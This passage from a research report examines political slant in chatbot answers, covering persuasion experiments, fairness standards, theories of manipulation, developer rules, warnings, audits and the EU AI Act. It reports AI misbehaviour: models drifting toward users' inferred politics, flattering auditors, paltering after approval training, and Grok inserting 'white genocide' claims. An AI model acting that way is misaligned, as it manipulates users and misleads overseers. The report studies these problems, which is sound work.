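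The test still differs from asking an ordinary question about values. The chatbot was told not to mention any harms and to steer web searches towards favourable studies, so it was more one-sided than a typical default answer. People also had the conversation because the researchers asked them to. Unlike the main experiment, this one had no analysis plan registered in advance, so the researchers had more freedom in choosing what to report.

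### Persistence and accumulation

Like framing effects, the effects of conversations with AI fade over time.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | More than a month | About a third |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Three weeks | About 60% |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | About nine weeks | About 16%, possibly none |

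The American election figure is less secure than it looks. Lin and colleagues calculated it from how closely each person's change after a month matched their change straight after the conversation. When they directly compared the two groups' preferences a month later, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Nobody knows how long the effect of the quiet remarks about basic income lasts, because the researchers cancelled a second follow-up survey after the first showed little effect.

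The social media figures allow a rough estimate of what regular use could do. They fit a steady loss of about 40% every three weeks. This would leave 0.168 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.036 SD after nine weeks, and the researchers observed 0.03. Suppose that someone had such a conversation every three weeks, and that each one added another 0.168 SD to whatever remained of the earlier ones. The effect just after each conversation would eventually settle at:

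0.168 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.42

This estimate is larger than the effect of one open argument about basic income, but it is almost certainly too high. A second conversation would repeat many of the arguments from the first, and people learn less from an argument they have already heard.

The evidence on basic income shows no sign that the effect builds up over time. Velez and colleagues asked participants one question about basic income every week, and the difference between the groups stayed close to zero without growing. But this was a weak test of repetition, because people in the slanted group averaged only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. No experiment has given people full slanted answers on the same subject over several months.

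### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) has the best figures on how often people raise politics with AI. It analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including news, research and dealings with government services. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

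Even at these low rates, someone who starts ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year that touch on politics, policy or social issues, and two or three about elections. Some people probably have far more and others none. Velez and colleagues think the people who raise politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions tend to be hardest to change.

The share of conversations about politics rises sharply when politics is in the news. On Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, which get less publicity. Many voters have no firm opinion on those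 contests, so a slant in Claude's answers could matter more. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a separate analysis based on Anthropic's data, also found that people use Claude for information more than for recommendations, and do so more often near elections.

Surveys by Epoch AI and Ipsos in March and April 2026 found that only 3% to 4% of American adults had used Claude in the previous week. The experimental chatbot provides a rough check with a different group of people, though researchers were paying them to use it. About 0.7% of their conversations with it concerned the midterms, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion.

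None of these figures shows how often people ask questions of value. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" and "How much do I owe my parents?" might not be classed as political, but a model's answer to either can favor some values over others.

### From individual shifts to public opinion

To see how many answers a small shift would change, suppose that people's opinions on a yes/no question follow a bell curve, that half of them are on each side, and that a slant moves everyone by the same small amount, *d* standard deviations. The people who change their answer are those who were within *d* of the dividing line. The curve's height at its centre is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so:

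change in the share answering yes ≈ 0.4 × *d*

For the quiet remarks about basic income, this gives 0.4 × 0.034 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. In a country with 100 million voters, that would be 1.4 million people. The margin between the two sides would change by twice as much, 2.8 points, because one side loses what the other gains, and many elections are decided by a smaller margin than that.

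The rule is only a rough guide. For the open conversation, it predicts a change of about 14 points, while Velez and colleagues observed 21. Answers on a five-point scale do not form a smooth bell curve, and the researchers counted neutral answers as opposition to the proposal, so the result depended on how many people were near the cutoff between neutral and supportive answers. For the quiet remarks, the prediction of 1.4 points fits the observed change of one point, but a prediction of zero or three would also fit.

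The effect is also smaller when the public is not evenly split. If 90% of people already agree with something, fewer than half as many people are close to switching sides as in an even split, so the same slant changes fewer than half as many answers. Few people would stop saying that human rights matter after reading a slanted answer, but more could change their minds about whether housing is a human right.

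The share of people who have a slanted conversation matters just as much. If everyone had the one about social media, the rule predicts an immediate change of 0.4 × 0.168, or about 6.7 points. If only one person in ten had it, the change across the population would be about 0.7 points immediately and about 0.1 points after nine weeks.

These calculations also assume that everyone moves in the same direction. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot argued against each person's own view, so supporters and opponents heard opposite arguments. A company with a single slant would also reach people who already agree with it. Science News reports that in the American election experiment, talking to a model that supported a person's own candidate had little effect on their preference.

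### What could make the influence larger or smaller

The basic income experiment tested one policy for eight weeks. The slant in a popular chatbot's default answers could cover more subjects and last much longer, but other features of ordinary life would weaken its influence.

| Feature of ordinary use | Probable effect on influence | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| One slant across many topics | Larger | Slant in the answers, but not its combined effect on users |
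| Years of use | Larger | Eight weeks of quiet remarks |
| One slant reaching many users | Larger | Shared slant across models, with its spread only simulated |
| Few conversations about politics | Smaller | Use of Claude and of one experimental chatbot |
| Firm opinions on prominent issues | Smaller | Open persuasion about candidates and a ballot proposal |
| Competing sources | Smaller | Present in the field experiment, but not measured separately |

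The most important gap is probably the number of topics studied. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that current models lean in a libertarian and left-wing direction across a range of subjects. A user might ask about prisons one month and taxes the next, and each answer could give slightly more weight to the same kind of consideration. The person's general outlook might gradually change even if the effect on any single opinion were too small to detect. This may also not happen, since people often hold inconsistent views across subjects. An experiment that measures opinions on only one policy cannot show which happens.

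A company that wanted more influence could also give stronger instructions or train its model to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect that this would make the slant easier for users and outside auditors to detect. They took the opening messages from 437 conversations in which the chatbot had mentioned basic income and instructed a model to persuade openly in its replies. A program that predicts which replies people prefer scored the subtler replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. An unintended default slant avoids this trade-off because it comes with answers that people already find satisfactory.

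The 0.034 SD effect already reflects the influence of competing sources, because participants could still read the news, talk to friends and use other chatbots during the eight weeks. Other sources offset a model's slant less when they share it, for instance when someone checks the model's answer against a second model with the same slant, or against a news article that a model helped to write.

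## What would count as a fair answer

An answer can lean towards one side without being unfair, because one side may have the better case. A critic who calls the leaning a fault needs a standard for what the answer should have been. Researchers and AI companies use at least four: equal treatment of the sides, coverage of every reasonable view, respect for commitments that states have already made, and influence that resembles the effect of careful discussion. Different answers to "How important are human rights?" would count as fair under different standards.

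### Equal treatment

Equal treatment gives each side of a dispute similar space, a similar tone and arguments of similar quality. The best case for this rule is that a company whose chatbot answers millions of people has no mandate to settle their moral disputes. Readers also can't see what an answer left out, so they benefit from a rule that the writer applies to everyone. Anyone can check whether an answer follows the rule by counting words, or by swapping the sides and seeing whether the treatment changes. Anthropic bases its even-handedness scores on a test of this kind.

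Both sample answers about human rights fail the test. A version that passed would give the two sides about the same space, attribute both views and leave out the closing verdict.

Critics object that equal treatment can create false balance, for example by giving the case for slavery as much room as the case against it. Someone also has to choose which sides to include. An answer about human rights could set universal rights against national sovereignty, individual rights against duties to family, or the right to free speech against the right to housing. If it covers only the first dispute, it leaves out the view of a socialist who thinks the usual list of rights does too little for the poor, even if both sides get equal space.

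*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues more generally that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, because people disagree about what is neutral and because bias enters through training data, algorithms and users' own behaviour. But the paper borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and it proposes eight techniques for approximating it. These apply to a single response, to all the responses of one system, or to all the models that people use.

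One-sided answers can balance out across users or across models. A model may be neutral overall if it gives one user the case for human rights and another the case for sovereignty. Models with opposite leans could also balance each other across a population, although the eight that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested all leaned the same way. Neither kind of balance would help a person who reads only one answer.

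### Every reasonable view

Many disputes have more than two sides. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a response "Overton-pluralistic" if it contains every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that people consider acceptable in public debate. If a model gives only one reasonable answer, the choice may be arbitrary or biased, and seeing the whole range encourages readers to deliberate.

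A long list of views is not enough, because some of them may be views that nobody holds or could defend. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs two measures, both of which compare the answer with a reference list of views that people support or regard as defensible:

coverage = (views in the answer that are on the list) / (all views on the list)

validity = (views in the answer that are on the list) / (all views in the answer)

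Suppose a panel lists five defensible views about human rights, and an answer presents four views, three of them from the list. Its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and its validity is 3/4 = 0.75. The fourth view is that a government may ignore human rights whenever they conflict with national tradition. If another panel lists the same five views and adds this one, the same answer has a coverage of 4/6 ≈ 0.67 and a validity of 4/4 = 1.

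The main objection to pluralism is that someone has to decide what is reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* acknowledges that the result depends on who proposed the views, who judged them and how the judges' disagreements were handled. One suggestion is to make the choice visible by keeping separate lists of reasonable views for different groups, but a developer would still have to decide which group's list applies when a stranger asks a question.

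Pluralism suits the human rights question better than equal treatment does, because the question contains several disputes and a pluralistic answer would cover the different views on each. However, measuring coverage shows only whether a view appears. The protection answer and the duties answer both mention the other side, so they could get similar scores while leaving readers with opposite impressions. Scoring pluralism therefore also requires measuring how much emphasis each view gets, and a pluralistic answer would probably need more than 82 words.

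### What states have already agreed

A developer that does not want to choose a morality can point to one that governments have endorsed. Javed and colleagues rely on this idea when they treat hedging about human rights as a fault. They also think that hedging more about some groups' rights than others' could be harmful, because it may affect how much readers value those groups. A reader could be influenced in this way and still support human rights in general.

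In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) assess AI models in general against human rights law. Their method has three steps: choose tasks in which a model could affect people's rights, measure potential harms, and work out what the results mean for each right. In a case study of five models that wrote political news, they treated one-sidedness as a threat to the reader's freedom of thought. A model poses this threat if it consistently over-represents some viewpoints or omits the alternatives.

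That argument is a problem for anyone who defends the protection answer by saying that human rights deserve promotion. A chatbot that gave everyone that answer would support human rights through selective emphasis, which on Raman and colleagues' view could itself interfere with a right. Commitment to human rights is therefore a reason to affirm them, but not to hide the serious arguments about them.

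Critics of the shared-commitment standard say it presents one tradition's moral language as everyone's. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, warn that making European human rights discourse universal could displace other legitimate ways of thinking. In 2021, they had an early version of GPT-3 summarise texts from different cultures. This version predated most of the training that makes a model behave as an assistant. Its summaries recast Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control.

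GPT-3's summaries better preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and its cultural agency, UNESCO. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated by many countries is less prone to this kind of distortion. But the model may have preserved these values because they were already common in its training text, over 93% of which was in English. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the model it used no longer exists.

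The critics' objection is weak against a plain statement that nobody should be a slave. Johnson and colleagues themselves distinguish pluralism from relativism, and accept that some values may be more coherent or better suited to a situation than others. The objection is much stronger against an answer that ranks individual rights above duties or social order as if everyone agreed. Governments' signatures are also imperfect evidence of what people think. When the General Assembly adopted the Declaration, the United Nations had 58 members, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule.

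Javed and colleagues applied their standard where it works best. They used only civil and political rights, and only the articles among those that emphasise the individual, so they did not ask about housing or health care. A treaty can establish that states have recognised a right and that it applies to every group. But asking how important a right is invites a comparison with prosperity, security and tradition, and a list of recognised rights does not determine how much weight each of those should get.

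### Judging how opinions change

Under a procedural standard, an answer's fairness depends on how it affects readers. If it moves their views in the same direction as a full and fair discussion would, its influence is probably legitimate. People who disagree about human rights could accept this test without first agreeing on what readers should conclude.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) builds such a test from deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same questions again. The change in average opinion is an estimate of how the public's views would change if people had the time and information to consider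 the matter properly.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls run between 2019 and 2023. Half of the twelve topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each person a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the others talked to it about travel. The researchers told the models to act as discussion partners and not to persuade.

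About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals and the others, and it held within party groups. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so answering the questions twice or using a chatbot does not by itself explain it. The six models did not differ reliably in their effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

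The spread of opinion did not narrow as it had in the polls. The table shows the changes on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Deliberative polls | Conversations with models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do. They did not test this explanation. The conversations may not have increased the spread, because the difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance.

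The correlation is good evidence against the fear that these models push people in directions unrelated to what they would think after careful discussion. It is a much weaker test of slant, because a shift that is the same for every proposal doesn't change the correlation. The table shows invented changes in support for three proposals.

| Proposal | Deliberative poll | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
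| First | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Third | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both chatbots' effects correlate perfectly with the poll's. But chatbot B raises support for every proposal by half a point more than deliberation did, including the second proposal, on which deliberation had no effect.

A slanted answer could also pass the test if it shifted readers' views in the same direction as the poll. Suppose careful discussion increases support for wind power, and a model praises wind power without mentioning its drawbacks. Support rises in both cases, but only the poll's participants have heard the objections. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar results can come from different mechanisms, and advise against training models to match the polls.

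Deliberative polls also have limits. Experts choose the briefing materials, so someone still has to decide what is balanced. All the data are American, and the researchers note that the method is rooted in Western liberal democracy, which other traditions may not accept as the measure of good influence. The benchmark would also wrongly count against a model that gave people a sound argument the poll had missed.

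None of the polls included a question about how important human rights are, though one included a question about whether chatbots should draw on the views of organisations in the user's country "regardless of their human rights records". For a direct test, researchers would need to run deliberative polls in several countries, with briefings by people who disagree about rights, and have other participants read a chatbot's ordinary answer. If the deliberators came to value economic rights more while the readers came to value them less, researchers would have good reason to examine the answer for a slant. Matching results would be reassuring, but the answer could still have left out something important.

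### An answer that uses several standards

The human rights question has both settled and disputed parts, so a writer can apply different standards to each. The following constructed example has 82 words, like the two earlier samples:

> Almost every government has formally accepted that everyone has a right to be free from torture and slavery. People disagree about how much further human rights extend. Some consider housing and health care as basic as free speech, and others see them as goals for governments to pursue as resources allow. Supporters of strong rights argue that these rights restrain rulers who would otherwise abuse people. Critics argue that such rights leave too little room for duties, social order and national traditions.

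The opening affirms what states have agreed, and does so for everyone. The answer then covers the disputed parts, giving 14 words to supporters of strong rights and 15 to their critics. It uses the same verb for both sides and ends without a verdict.

People could still fairly complain about this answer. Someone who thinks that rights plainly outweigh tradition would call the last two sentences false balance. A critic of human rights might object that beginning with torture wins the reader's sympathy for one side. The answer also omits the socialist's complaint about equality. These objections conflict, and no rewording would satisfy them all, but each concerns a smaller fault than those in the earlier samples.

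### When influence becomes manipulation

An answer can be unfair without manipulating anyone. Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation lies somewhere between honest argument and force, but they disagree about what makes it wrong.

On one common view, manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts influence as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. A subliminal advertisement is a clear case, but the duties answer is not, because it gives readers reasons they can think about. However, this view does not easily account for con artists, who may engage their victims' reasoning thoroughly with carefully selected evidence.

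The philosopher Robert Noggle's account handles such cases better. He holds that a manipulator tries to get someone to make what the manipulator considers a mistake, which may be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to something minor. A speechwriter who considers national sovereignty unimportant but dwells on it to weaken support for human rights is therefore manipulating the audience. A colleague who sincerely thinks sovereignty is central could write the same speech without manipulating anybody. If Noggle is right, nobody can tell from the text alone whether a slanted answer is manipulative.

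Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum emphasise secrecy instead. In their account, manipulators covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. The chatbot with hidden instructions to argue about basic income comes close to this. The usual objection is that some manipulation is open, as when a person recognises a relative's guilt trip and still gives in to it.

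Under both Noggle's account and the secrecy account, manipulation requires somebody to be trying to influence the reader. A slant that nobody intended or knew about would therefore not be manipulation, even if it changed opinions as much as a deliberate one.

Michael Klenk's account comes closer to including unintended slant. Klenk sees manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator wants to influence people but does not care whether the method helps them see good reasons. The manipulator need not want to mislead anyone. A company that trained a model to win users' approval, without checking whether the answers informed them, might meet this description. The simulated shop, where such training increased paltering, is a plausible example. But a company that only wants satisfied customers may not be trying to change what they think about human rights, and then even Klenk's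 account may not apply.

The developer's knowledge also matters. Before anyone measures a slant, the developer can honestly call it an accident. That defence is much weaker if reliable measurements show a slant and the developer keeps it because users like the answers. Whether a model has intentions is disputed, but people choose its training and write its instructions, so they can be responsible either way.

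A slant can be objectionable even if it manipulates nobody. Besides manipulation, Hewitt and colleagues list the worries that AI influence could shift political support undemocratically and that it could move opinions without regard to the truth. An accidental slant in a popular chatbot could give one side of a dispute an advantage that its opponents have no way to contest.

### What developers have written down

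OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how each company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that answering objectively remains one of the stronger defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Implicit cues can override only the Spec's weaker defaults, a distinction drawn from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). A person who writes "illegal immigrants", or who has a long history of conservative questions, has therefore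 not asked for a conservative answer.

An OpenAI model breaks that rule when it moves towards the politics suggested by a user's vocabulary or stored conversations, as researchers have found happens. The rule may be hard to follow, because under the new Spec the model should also use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. It has to learn preferences such as a liking for short answers without shifting its answers towards the user's politics.

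In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's Spec also warns against the opposite error, saying that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may raise information or consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. In an answer about human rights, the model could therefore mention that most rights have limits, but it should not quietly lead the reader towards the opinion it predicts they will reach.

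OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines objectivity with some firm commitments. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes an earlier version that told the model to represent significant viewpoints fairly without an "editorial stance", but gave an unequivocal yes as the sample reply to "Do Black lives matter?" The 2025 version also calls human rights "paramount" to the company's mission, in a set of red-line principles that Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. These principles state what OpenAI will permit its models to do, but they don't specify how much space a model should give to critics of economic rights.

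Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should not deliberately create false impressions, even through true statements (paltering) or selective framing. This rule does not obviously cover an unintended slant that changes a reader's priorities without creating false beliefs.

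Anthropic trains Claude to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where the company believes "reasonable people can disagree". Fortune (2025) lists rules from Claude's standing instructions, such as using neutral terms, avoiding persuasive rhetoric and not volunteering political opinions. Claude should also be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its supporters would think the writer shared it.

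Both companies' rules resemble a mix of equal treatment and pluralism, and they have the problems of both. Someone at the company, or the model itself, still has to judge which disagreements are reasonable. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

The rules also describe aims, not results. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Anthropic argues that publishing the constitution lets people see which behaviour is intended and which is not. Publication does this fairly well for the libertarian and left-wing lean that researchers found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because that lean conflicts with the company's stated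 aims. It would help less if an OpenAI model stressed protection from abuse whenever someone asked about human rights, because a company that calls those rights paramount might well regard that emphasis as correct.

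## Whether warnings, AI literacy and rules reduce the influence

Companies have written rules against slanted answers, but their models still give them. Readers can try to protect themselves, outsiders can monitor what models write, and governments can set conditions. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies, mostly against models that openly argued for a position.

### Warnings before a conversation

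Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences. It said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may stress one side of an issue. The researchers showed the warning to a random share of participants in two experiments. In the first, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The researchers told the models to change people's minds, usually by arguing against each person's initial view.

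The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The percentage may be too low, because people who start with a strong opinion often give a milder answer the second time even if nothing persuaded them, and a warning can't prevent that part of the change. Trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance.

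Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the one that named the side reduced it by 3.5, though both estimates are imprecise.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a different result for general warnings. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation. The table shows how far people moved towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4.

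| Message before the conversation | Average change | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| AI may be biased, although developers try to correct this | About 1.2 | None detected |
| ChatGPT's training data favour the other party's views | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the OpenAI chief executive's links to the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. Afterwards, they trusted AI less and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions.

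Making people suspicious of a source can lead them to resist good arguments as well as slanted ones. In this experiment, the model truthfully presented the experts' view, so that resistance kept some people from correcting a mistaken belief. Among people who firmly held the belief, 34.4% of those who received no warning abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of those who received the strongest warning.

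The general warning in this experiment could have had a small effect that the researchers missed. DiGiuseppe and Robison's margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 16%, far less than the 46% that Orchinik and Rand found for their general warning. The wording may explain the difference. Orchinik and Rand told people that a model can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", while DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning said that developers work to make answers balanced, which may have reassured people. The topics also differed. One team chose political disputes with reasonable arguments on both sides, and the other chose beliefs that experts largely reject. Testing both wordings on the same topics would help show whether the wording explains the difference.

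### Why warnings failed for writers

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warnings did not protect people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete assistant. The warnings probably did not fail for lack of detail. The researchers told writers that the assistant was biased, and in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, naming the direction of the slant added no protection. Naming the direction did help in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but there the researchers told people that the model was biased against their own party, which gave them a motive to resist.

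Whether the persuasion is open seems to matter more. When a model argues openly, its first reply confirms the warning, and the reader can object. An autocomplete suggestion is a few reasonable words in the middle of a sentence, and most writers considered the suggestions balanced. Recognising a slant may not be enough either. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that people who noticed their chatbot's bias were less influenced by it, although people who said they knew more about AI were sometimes less influenced.

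A warning may also be less useful when people write with an AI assistant. If they partly infer their opinions from what they have just written, distrusting the assistant won't help much, because the words seem to be their own.

These experiments differ in several ways, so they can't show which difference matters most. With an ordinary answer about human rights, the user reads the text, as in the conversation experiments, but the slant is subtle, as in the writing experiments. A direct test could show people the protection answer with and without a warning, then compare how important they think human rights are.

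### Learning how models work

A longer lesson can also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a roughly 15-minute exercise in which people play a language model being trained. Afterwards, participants were less likely to be persuaded by AI in several realistic scenarios.

The exercise raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire and did not change their trust in AI. But neither literacy nor trust predicted who was persuaded, so it is unclear how the exercise protected people. A school course could raise literacy scores just as much and give no protection. The AI in the scenarios was also trying to persuade, so the result is weak evidence about default answers.

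### Three habits for readers

A reader who suspects a slant can ask the model for the strongest opposing case, reword the question or compare answers from several models. Researchers have tested the ideas behind these habits, but apparently haven't tested whether people who adopt them are less influenced by slanted answers.

Asking the AI for the opposing case is the best-supported way to reduce its influence. In framing experiments, people who heard both sides tended to choose the position that fitted their own values. Current models can usually supply the other side, judging by their high scores on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. A reader of the protection answer could ask for the best case against giving rights priority and would probably get the arguments about duties and sovereignty in full.

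But the opposing case can also persuade people. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two well-known moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley, then received a model's argument against their answer. Afterwards, 32% reversed their judgement on whether to pull a switch so that the trolley kills one person instead of several, and 37% reversed theirs on whether to push a person off a footbridge to stop it. The researchers did not test arguments written by people, which might have worked equally well. A reader who already had a balanced answer could therefore end up with a less balanced view after asking for one side's best case. Asking for both sides at equal length is probably safer.

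A more demanding option is for readers to argue the other side themselves. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) cites classroom experiments in which students who argued against their own position became less polarised. It also cites the theory that people's own arguments change their minds more durably than other people's arguments do.

Rewording a question often produces much the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on 30 questions, each worded five ways, and collected 20 answers to every version. The average similarity between answers was 0.82 when the wording was the same and 0.78 when it differed. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that swapping one side's vocabulary for the other's has more effect. A reader who asks once about "undocumented migrants" and once about "illegal immigrants" can see how much the answer depends on the wording, but can't detect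 a slant that both answers share.

Comparing models has the same weakness, because models often share a slant. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with people's answers to the same prompts. In almost every language, answers from different model families were more alike than answers from different people. The eight exceptions all involved two very small models that wrote incoherently outside English. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) warns researchers that simulating people with several models does not produce several populations. Likewise, a reader who gets the same answer from three chatbots has not received three independent opinions.

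Models differ somewhat by origin. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, describes evidence that they tend to adopt the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them. Readers might therefore learn more by comparing an American model with a Chinese one than by comparing two American ones. However, the three Chinese models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested leaned in the same libertarian and left-wing direction as the American ones. An article by someone who openly holds the opposing view is probably a better check on a chatbot's answer than another chatbot.

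### Balanced answers

Developers can instruct or train a model to present both sides, which protects readers who never suspect a slant. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), researchers asked liberals and conservatives to rate answers on 20 political issues, including one deliberately balanced answer for each issue. On 85% of the issues, no other answer won more approval than the balanced one from one side without winning less from the other. Grok's default answer met this standard on only 5%.

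People still preferred answers that took their own side, so a company that offers balanced answers could lose users to one that tells them what they want to hear. Approval of an answer also doesn't show whether it influenced anyone.

The experiment on social media by Velez and colleagues is more direct evidence that balance reduces a shift in opinion, because it compared a one-sided chatbot with a balanced one. The gap between the two groups suggests that replacing the one-sided instructions with the balanced ones would prevent a shift of about 0.17 SD. The experiment had no group that discussed a different topic, so we don't know how far the balanced conversations themselves moved people.

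Training for balance is harder to assess, because outsiders have no version of a model such as Claude without that training.

### Repeated audits

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. This was obvious without an audit, but a small change of emphasis is much harder to spot because each user sees only a few answers and has nothing to compare them with.

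Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect even a subtle change in a chatbot, since it can persuade people only through what it writes. An auditor would ask the chatbot the same questions every week and measure the same features of its answers, such as the share of words each argument gets. The auditor would need to ask each question many times because a model's answers vary.

Suppose that the argument about protection from abusive governments normally takes up 27% of an answer about human rights, and that single answers typically differ from this average by 5 percentage points (both numbers are invented). If the auditor collects 100 answers a week, chance alone would typically change the average from one week to the next by:

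5 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

A rise from 27% to 29% would be nearly three times as large and would give the auditor good reason to ask the company what it had changed. An auditor who tracks hundreds of arguments will see some rises this large by chance and should check whether they persist. A company that steered its model across many topics would be easier to catch, because the change would appear in more answers.

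This method could also reveal a slant that a routine update introduced by accident. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) recommends regular audits to understand developers' intentions and interference by states. It also calls for better methods of telling whether a bias comes from a model's safety rules or its training data. A change in a model's answers doesn't show what caused it, and an audit that looks only for changes will miss a slant the model has always had.

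Personalised answers are a bigger problem for audits. Auditors usually send questions through an interface for programmers (an API), while most people use an app, which adds instructions, tools and often a memory of earlier conversations. According to the Center for Information Technology Policy, a model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. An audit through the API could therefore show no change while liberal and conservative users receive increasingly different answers.

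The Center for Information Technology Policy avoided this problem by testing real users' accounts. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide anything personal. This method comes much closer to showing what people see, but repeating it every week would be expensive, and people who let researchers use their accounts may not be typical users.

A model may also adapt its answers to the auditor. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that standard questionnaires partly measure how a model adjusts to the sort of person who seems to be asking. If an update made a model more sycophantic, an audit could show a political shift that ordinary users never experience.

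### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits several uses of AI, including harmful manipulation. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains that the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and that the European Commission's guidelines on them are not binding. Companies that break the prohibitions can be fined up to 7% of their global annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*.

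The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises the conditions for prohibited manipulation, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that a case must meet all of them for the prohibition to apply. The table applies these conditions to a slanted default answer about human rights.

| Condition | Would the answer meet it? |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful, because readers can see and consider the arguments |
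| Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially | Unlikely, because a small change of attitude may not affect behaviour |
| It appreciably impairs an informed decision and leads to one the person would not otherwise have made | Hard to show, because most readers are not making a decision |
| It is reasonably likely to cause significant harm | Unlikely |

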